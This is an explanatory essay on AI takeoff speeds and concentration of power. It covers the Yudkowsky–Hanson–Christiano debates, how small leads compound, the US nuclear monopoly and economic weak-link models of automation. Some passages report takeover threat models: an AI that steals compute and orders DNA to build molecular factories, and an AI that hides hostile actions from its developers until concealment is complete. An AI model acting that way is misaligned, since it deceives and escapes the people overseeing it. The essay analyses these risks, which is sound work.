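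A reader answered that computers already do much of the work of designing chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened. Each generation is harder to design than the last, so it takes better tools just to keep up the pace. This is a good reason to expect harder problems to absorb some of the benefit of smarter machines. It is less persuasive against a millionfold increase in the speed of thinking, which is far outside the experience that produced the trend. But thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a factory crane, so hardware development would probably speed up by much less than a millionfold.

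The two sides also accuse each other of choosing their conclusions. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains that people can always find a suitable comparison afterwards. If one AI takes over, they will say it was like the origin of life, and if the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the invention of agriculture. Defenders of the outside view, quoted in the same discussion, reply that people always find reasons why their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom.

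Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of a historical case that would test his method against extrapolating trends. Von Foerster's population formula, which failed once birth rates fell, is arguably such a case. But growth slowed, which few people looking only at the accelerating curve would have guessed. Someone who expects a trend to break still has to show which way it will go. Yudkowsky's argument about the direction of the break is fairly strong, but his argument about its size is weak.

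### Keeping the gains and doing without the economy

Hanson agreed that early humans kept their advantage to themselves, because they had no way to pass better brains to chimpanzees. Among humans, though, inventions spread by imitation and communication, and he asked Yudkowsky what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to others. Yudkowsky answered that the important gains would be rewrites of the AI's own mind, and a person can't install a better cortex. This explains why people might fall behind, but not why other AIs would. Rival laboratories could still copy or rediscover a better design, so whether one project could break away depends on secrecy and on how fast the leader moves.

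His 2013 scenario describes how an AI could come to do without the outside economy. The AI first rewrites its own code and buys or steals time on many more computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. By the time these improvements run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. These make faster processors and whatever else it needs.

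The scenario needs the outside economy at first, but only for a few things that anyone can order. It therefore partly answers Hanson's essay on autarky, since a project need not make everything itself if it can buy a few inputs and replace the rest. AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, has since made great progress on predicting protein structures, without any AI first having to improve itself. This step was therefore easier than the scenario assumed. But good predictions have not led to molecular factories, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the later steps.

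Hanson's view implies that one AI could contribute only a tiny part of the world's progress, because billions of people contribute the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that large numbers of people combine their efforts so effectively. His outline cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large crowd of opponents. He thinks that teams of up to about five people work fairly efficiently, but that the returns fall sharply as groups grow to thousands or millions. A reader pointed out that the thousands of physicists at CERN do things no small team could. Chess is especially hard for a crowd because its members have to agree on each move, whereas people in an economy can do separate jobs. The match is decent evidence that one excellent mind can beat many ordinary ones at a single problem, but AI research involves many problems at once.

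### Why a slightly worse version should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration that many people share, rather than a breakthrough inside a small group. Because many groups want the rewards, he reasons, someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone can build an extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that earlier ones had transformed.

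The argument also applies to investment. If it is worth paying a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth paying half as much for a less capable one that could still transform the world. Whoever did so would have earned enormous profits for six months, so a sudden jump requires everyone to have overlooked this opportunity.

Christiano thinks one project breaks away mainly in fields where few people are trying. In the 2021 exchange, he explained AlphaGo by saying that individual programmers had written the best Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected AI to attract so much money before it became dangerous that no newcomer could do anything similar.

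Christiano also asked when AI would overtake people as a source of AI progress. He guessed that if AI's contribution grew smoothly, its impact would still take about a year to double when it passed the human contribution. He saw no reason why AI should remain unimportant until its impact could double in ten seconds. After the one-year doubling, the speed of research might double again in six months, then in three. On this hyperbolic path, all the doublings would fit into two years, so even gradual progress would leave little time to react once it was under way.

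Although Christiano is called a gradualist, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own four-year test, at about 30%. He gave the stranger world that Yudkowsky expected a 10 to 20% chance.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but expected it to have a much smaller effect than its successor. He argued that a system can have 95% of the technology and almost none of the impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, yet they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. He also asked where to find a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and had a tenth of its transactions.

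These examples show that a nearly complete invention can be worth very little. But Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars, and Amazon also took decades to become a giant. The ideas may have been sudden, but their effects on the world were slow enough for everyone to see. Christiano cared mainly about effects. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view on whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology, but he claimed that they could do practically the same things. In his view, if an AI could take off in a day, one that could take off in a month should have existed years earlier, and it would have taken off first.

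Yudkowsky had a stronger reply, about thresholds in the outside world. Suppose an AI wants to act against its developers without their noticing. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to do nothing. Once it is confident of hiding everything, it can act. A slight rise in its ability could therefore change its behaviour completely, even if every measure of that ability had improved smoothly. This requires an AI with hostile aims and the patience to wait.

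He also doubted that heavy investment fills every gap. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic reactor for a tiny part of military research. Many companies were investing billions in better software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo. A trillion dollars could go into AI and the decisive system could still come from a neglected part of the field. Yudkowsky compared Christiano's picture to a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are important truths that few people know but someone could discover.

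Christiano's argument faces a serious difficulty because whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundaries. Flight was a crowded field if it includes balloons, but not if it means only aeroplanes with engines. Anyone who draws the boundary after the event can make every surprise seem to come from an uncrowded field. Christiano's claim is easier to test when he applies it to abilities people already pay a great deal for, such as writing software. If he is right, an unknown team should rarely go from nothing to far better than everyone else at such a task.

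### What language models have shown so far

Coding is the clearest case since 2021 in which Christiano's picture held up. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before any catastrophe. At the time he thought OpenAI's Codex was still not useful, whereas Yudkowsky was struck by how suddenly it had appeared. By late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They reached that level through many releases from several competing companies, none of which went from useless to superhuman in one step.

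Christiano was also mostly right about investment. He imagined it rising into the trillions before takeoff, partly in hopes of future profit, and Yudkowsky said this sounded more or less ruled out by his own model. For 2026 alone, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Christiano's forecast has not fully come true, because most of that money pays for buildings and equipment rather than research, and he had also expected revenues in the trillions. But single programmers plainly no longer set the records in AI.

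He did worse on a question about concentration. He expected competitors to erode the high markup on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia to do worse than other companies that would benefit from AI. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company during the boom that followed. Heavy spending did not quickly remove its lead, though selling chips to everyone is very different from having an AI that far outpaces all rivals.

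Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Astral Codex Ten post had suggested moving a little towards Yudkowsky's view if this happened, which is about right. Even if Yudkowsky's probability had been twice Christiano's, someone who had given their views equal weight should now favour Yudkowsky's by only two to one. The result shows that AI improved faster than Christiano expected at one task, which is weak evidence about whether a single project will break away.

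Language models count against Hanson's view of intelligence. He had expected many separate tools, but a single training method produced systems that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky considered this part of Hanson's position refuted as early as GPT-3. One could answer that the models still contain a vast number of specific skills, learned from a vast amount of text instead of written by programmers. But the economics of competition depend on how many insights a developer needs, and that number seems to have been smaller than Hanson thought. Those insights also spread between companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in 2017, and many other companies built on it.

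Whether the models themselves arrived suddenly depends on the measure. In the comments that the Astral Codex Ten post discusses, Matthew Barnett noted that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a system predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have used such scores to predict which level would bring useful abilities. A model might be largely useless at a score of 0.90 and useful at 0.80. Both points are correct, because the trend was good evidence that models would keep improving but not of what they would be able to do.

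None of this has tested Christiano's main prediction, because world output is still growing at its usual pace. His argument also implied that AI would transform the economy before extremely powerful systems appeared. If such systems arrived within the next year or two and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. The sooner someone expects extremely powerful AI, the harder it is for them to keep expecting a slow takeoff in this sense.

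Yudkowsky's side can also say that language models are not the systems it was worried about. In 2021 he allowed that powerful AI might come from the area where everyone was already investing, but he thought this was less typical of the history of technology. *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) still expects a decisive new idea, closer to how the brain's cortex learns, to come from outside the current approach. One commenter there thinks the cortex does roughly what language models already do, and that the missing parts will look like additions to those models. If the commenter is right, the companies that build today's models are well placed to add them, and a small outsider is not. If a wholly different method is needed, the steady progress of language models is much weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff.

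*Foom and Doom 1* also argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must name something that limits progress and is slow to fix, and can't just say of each ingredient that another would be the limit if that one were easy to improve. Another commenter suggests computing power as the limit. In principle, going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human might take only 30 to 300 times more computing, if developers adapted their methods well at each stage. In practice, the commenter expects each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AIs match top humans. At that rate, covering the same range, which is 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times more computing. A project that already had a few hundred times more computing than it was using could make the smaller increase almost at once, but the larger one would require years of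 building or much better algorithms.

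## When a small lead becomes a large one

Christiano expects AI to speed up growth smoothly, but smooth growth can still be unevenly shared. If growth keeps accelerating, a player who starts slightly ahead can end up far ahead without any breakthrough, because they reach the period of fast growth first.

### The arithmetic of a six-month lead

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one six months ahead of the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.41 times (the square root of 2) as capable as the follower, though the absolute gap between them grows.

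Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio changes as well. Let the leader's capability be *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date in years and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. The follower has the same formula with *T* moved six months later, so

leader ÷ follower = 1 + 0.5/(*T* − *t*)

| Time left before *T* | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
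| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| About 5 weeks | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.9 | 27 |

Five years before *T*, only a careful test could tell the two laboratories apart. The follower never slows down, and it always reaches the leader's current level exactly six months later. But as *T* approaches, the leader advances so much in six months that the gap between them becomes large.

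A small lead can become a large one even if growth isn't hyperbolic. A six-month lead is worth half a doubling if capability doubles every year, but six doublings if it doubles every month, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) likewise concludes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Ord mentions this only briefly, in a paper mostly about how explosive such growth could get.

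The gap closes again if capability reaches a ceiling. Suppose neither laboratory can get above 10 on the scale in the table. When the leader reaches 10, it is six times as capable as the follower, which catches up six months later. For nearly five of those months, the leader is still at least twice as capable. This temporary advantage matters only if the leader can use it to get something that lasts.

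### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world, whether or not it chooses to. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that gaining this advantage depends on the gap between the leader and the followers, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap.

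If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If the change takes decades, many projects will go through it together. Bostrom also considers a case in between. Suppose the change takes a year and the second project is six months behind. For the first nine months, people still do most of the work of improving the AI. After that the AI does most of it, and three months later it is far beyond human level. The leader wins even though the two takeoffs overlap, because when it finishes, the follower is still three months away from the point where its own AI does most of the work.

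A six-month lead would not be unusual. In six Cold War races that Bostrom examined, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. Bostrom doubts that copying always helps a follower catch up. A laboratory with much older methods and machines may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it learns about them, just as a cyclist who falls too far back can no longer shelter behind the riders in front.

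Christiano replied in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because inventors gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. This objection was stronger in 2014 than it is now. The largest technology companies now have capital budgets above $100 billion a year, so they would need only a hundredfold gain, which is still enormous, to reach the same output.

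A reader objected that a project could take over by stealing, without producing more than the rest of the world. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the assets of a dominant firm. He was more worried about a sudden change in the relative value of resources. If AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them by value.

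Even extremely capable AI would not necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage. As Grace points out, the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity but belong to thousands of owners with different aims.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could gain such an advantage even in the gradual future Christiano expected, which he compared to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, as with Germany in 1939 against everyone in 1910. A lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, should therefore be enough. The project would not have to out-invent the rest of the world,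 because it could read everyone else's work while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would get such an opportunity at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (the initials stand for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a laboratory has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain 10 ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give the laboratory a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas.

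He compares the projects to two identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway. If one starts three seconds behind the other, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. The two laboratories in the table behave this way because each relies entirely on its own work. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

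Whether acceleration widens a lead depends largely on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo guesses that a single company would probably get a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He doesn't derive the figure, and it seems low if the other 70% is public.

Shared suppliers, products that rivals can study and employees who change jobs also shorten a lead, as they do in other industries. The leader can resist by keeping secrets and by reinvesting its profits in more computers and researchers. It can also sabotage competitors or lobby for rules that keep them out. But copying has to be very fast to stop the gap from widening. If it cut the six-month lead in the table to three months, it would only delay the point when the leader becomes six times as capable as the follower, from five weeks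 before *T* to about 18 days before.

Kokotajlo expects research to speed up much more than spying and leaks, since people will still do most of the spying and leaking. He also thinks a company can guard its secrets better than a country can. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But a country has far more resources than a company. Christiano accepted that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he did not think a company could.

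### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States had a lead of this kind from 1945 to 1949. A secret project built the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. But the United States never turned this advantage into lasting dominance.

One reason is that it had very few bombs. The figures come from the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993).

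| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

*The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400 bombs, and that the armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble even the few they had. By that estimate, the United States had about 3% of the bombs it needed in 1947 and less than half when its monopoly ended. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly, so the monopoly was only beginning to be useful when it ended. The arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but by then the Soviet Union had thousands of its own.

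The Past's *The ultimate arms race* notes that the government also had no clear plan for using the bombs. A few prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike. The government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. A first strike might have failed anyway. One reader of Grace's post pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

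Secrecy gave the United States only limited protection. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project stole designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. As Kokotajlo observes, it took four more years to build a bomb.

Some of these obstacles would also slow a leader in AI. Every copy of a model needs chips to run, and chips take time to make. Unlike the United States in 1945, a country that seemed about to dominate the world would face rivals with nuclear weapons, who might sabotage its data centres or threaten war while they still could.

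Other obstacles might be much smaller. An AI might help design its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do. A company that has trained a model can immediately run it on every suitable computer it owns, so it would not have to wait years for the first few dozen copies. Bostrom adds that an AI acting for itself might have neither the moral scruples nor the internal disagreements that restrain governments, and that a large enough technical lead could make victory almost free of casualties. The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a lead of several years does not guarantee control of the world, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could speed up its own development.

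### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without fighting anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether the country that leads in AI could do this through economic growth alone. The argument assumes that AI and robots can eventually do all human work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would accelerate. Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative and says that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

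The model gives every economy the same hyperbolic equation,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. A larger economy accelerates sooner. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and neither trade nor share technology. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. Neither bloc has had a sudden jump.

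Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would have about 70% of the total. Britain is a weak precedent, since it started small and never came close to half. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

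No country can make advanced chips alone, so leaving the world market would hurt its economy. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. If the leader's economy were doubling every year, it would recover in about 19 months, assuming it could keep growing that fast without the imports. If it first had to rediscover how to make ASML's machines, recovery could take much longer.

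Forethought takes copying more seriously than any other objection. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would profit by having their AIs show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought thinks the most likely version of this is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

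A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects far fewer leaks once AIs do the research, because no human employee will know the important secrets. The commenter argues that even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a reasonable point about spies, but customers could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

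The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Some might refuse to join because they could be among the 25. This risk is smaller within a single country, because its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

An economic lead might not last either. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, other countries could catch up, just as the second laboratory does when capability has a ceiling. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could stay ahead permanently.

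A single company would find all this much harder. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which Forethought puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, its machines and factories would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that, soon after AI reached human level, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company might first use its AI to improve the AI's own software far beyond human level.

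## How bottlenecks keep a local advance from moving the whole economy

Forethought's calculation assumes that AI and robots can eventually do all human work. If they can do only part of it, even an enormous advance in that part may do little for the economy as a whole. Economists use the terms "weak links" and "bottlenecks" for the tasks that hold everything else back. Yudkowsky made the point that designing vaccines faster doesn't speed up their approval. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, says the same about cancer drugs. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test and approve, instant design still leaves a wait of eight years.

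### The weak-link formula

How much an unimproved task matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A bakery can't make up for a missing oven with extra flour, so *σ* is close to zero for those two inputs. Below one, every input is essential. The standard formula for output from many tasks is

output = (*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *Y*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + …)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

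where *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. It is easiest to follow when *σ* is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1 and

output = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …)

When two tasks are at 10 each, output is 5. Raising one of them to 1,000 increases output to 9.9, and raising it to infinity increases output to 10. The same formula applies to the drug example, where each term in the brackets is the time one stage takes.

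To find the gain from making one task free, let *s* be its share of total spending. In a competitive market, this is also its term's share of the sum in the brackets. As the amount of the task goes to infinity, its term shrinks to zero, because the exponent is negative. What remains is 1 − *s* of the old sum, so

new output ÷ old output = (1 − *s*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Software is about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 0.5, infinite free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. If *σ* is 0.8, it would multiply output by (1 ÷ 0.98)⁴, a gain of about 8%. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the software example in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They also consider free cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, which they treat as a third of output.

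| *σ* | Output after software becomes free | Output after cognitive work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 0.95 | 1.5 times | about 2,200 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The gains stay modest over much of the range, then become absurdly large as *σ* nears one. When *σ* equals one, no task is essential, so a single free task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti reasonably take this as a sign that *σ* must be below one.

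The table holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out one large benefit. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who now do it could take other jobs. If they were as good at those jobs as the people already in them, the remaining two-thirds of the economy would have 50% more workers and machines, and with *σ* at 0.3 total output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%. Most accountants would be poor electricians at first, so the true figure is probably between the two. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their full growth model.

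The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes the argument without *σ*. It says that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that these make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by only 20%. With *σ* at 0.5 and no movement of workers, doubling the output of a fifth of the economy would add 11%. But even a 20% gain would be large if it came quickly. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth, nearly doubling it.

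### How easily one task replaces another

Much depends on *σ*, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The studies they cite estimate how easily machines replace workers in general, and mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that *σ* between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because they include cases in which firms responded by automating more tasks.

They also look at computers' share of income in American private business. If *σ* is below one, something that becomes very cheap should take a smaller share of income, because people can use only so much of it before other things limit them. Computers' share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power has become far cheaper.

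This is decent evidence that *σ* is below one, but not that it is as low as 0.3. If *σ* were 0.3 and nothing else changed, even a tenfold fall in the price of computing would have cut the share from 4.3% to about 0.9%. The share actually fell much less, presumably because computers were also taking over new tasks.

Radiology is a more familiar example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, as Jones points out. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when software speeds up the reading, the rest of their work can become more valuable. Demand for scans may have grown for other reasons too, so one profession is weak evidence about *σ*.

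### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link formula to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automating a task raises productivity only after the switch, as the machine keeps getting cheaper, because a firm switches when both cost the same. If a worker and a machine both cost $100 for a job this year, and the machine's cost falls by 5% a year, the machine does the job for about $36 after twenty years, while the worker still costs about $100.

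This leads to a simple equation for productivity growth:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1% a year plus 0.35 × 3.6%, which matches actual productivity growth of about 1.2% a year. By these estimates, nearly all of that growth came from machines that improved faster than people.

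The estimate requires knowing which tasks machines had taken over by each date, and official statistics don't record that. Jones and Tonetti therefore used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that looks up sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least a hundred tasks that had been essential to an industry since 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what percentage of each task was automated at various dates. For private business as a whole, the average was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

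These percentages are the least certain part of the work. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. When they halve the automation rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, in which case automation would explain almost nothing. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports no net change in the overall level of automation in Hanson's data on jobs, though it adds that changes in how people use words may hide one. This doesn't quite conflict with Jones and Tonetti's findings, because a survey of existing jobs can miss tasks that no longer need a worker.

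In an imaginary history where automation stops in 1950, machines keep improving at their actual pace, but firms can use them only for the tasks they had already automated. Annual productivity growth in private business is then at least 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87% of the total. Over 73 years, productivity rises by about 12% instead of growing 2.4-fold. The machines become extremely good at their old tasks, but this adds little to overall productivity because people still do everything else at roughly the old speed.

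In the same exercise, single industries lose less growth. Stopping automation in 1987 removes 57% of later productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers. Stopping it in 1950 removes 28% in farming. For private business, the share removed is 57% if *σ* is 0.1 and 134% if *σ* is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity fell. The exercise assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines just as fast when nobody could put them to new uses, which is doubtful.

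If the result is even roughly right, it supports the economist on both pace and concentration. Growth came from extending machines to thousands of different tasks, which required many firms in many industries. A project that became superb at a few tasks would be in the same position as the frozen economy.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run two versions of the model. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people improve at 0.5% a year, a rate Jones and Tonetti chose partly by introspection.

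| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for more than a century | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

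Growth accelerates in both versions, but the weak links slow the acceleration. In the computer version, output would reach infinity in about 23 years if it followed a simple hyperbola with the same starting growth and strength of feedback. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because people still have to do the tasks that machines can't yet do. This explosion would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since output would double over a four-year period well before it doubled within a single year.

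The computer version is better read as a path that could start later than as a forecast. As a forecast it is already wrong, because the American economy has not grown by 4% to 6% a year per person since 2020. If the path started now, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, however good the machines become. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the private-business version, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which path the economy was on.

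In a middle case, the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth in the private-business version then approaches 19% a year, but extremely slowly. That figure depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth would explode. These differences are well within the margin of error, because the estimates rest on ChatGPT's reading of industrial history. The slow simulation is therefore not good evidence against very fast growth in the distant future.

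The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, and they differ between versions. In the January version, stopping automation in 1950 removed essentially all productivity growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at "around half". The extra income in 2060 went from 19% in January to 13% in March and 15% in Jones's May slides, which also raised growth in the computer version to 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released a further version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November, which may have changed the figures again. The acceleration was slow in every version from January to May, which matters more than the exact figures.

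### Why useful inventions spread slowly

Weak links limit how much an invention can add to output, even if everyone adopts it at once. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy, determines how long the gain takes to arrive. An invention that will eventually raise output by half adds about 4% a year to growth if it spreads in ten years, but only 1% a year if it takes forty. A weak link continues to limit output after the technology has spread, until someone finds a way to improve it.

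The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900, and didn't reach half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little.

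The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, build lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required new factories, and engineers and architects trained to design them. Firms whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the growth of electric motors.

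Other technologies have also spread slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries, and found that on average a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived sooner. The average includes poor countries that lacked the money or the infrastructure, and it doesn't count the time firms needed to learn to use a technology well after it arrived.

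Syverson (2026) says that general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, have sped up productivity growth, and that AI is plausibly the newest of them. Jones sees no lasting change in the 2% trend. Both can be right if each technology brings a surge in growth, like that of the 1920s, that fades after a decade or two.

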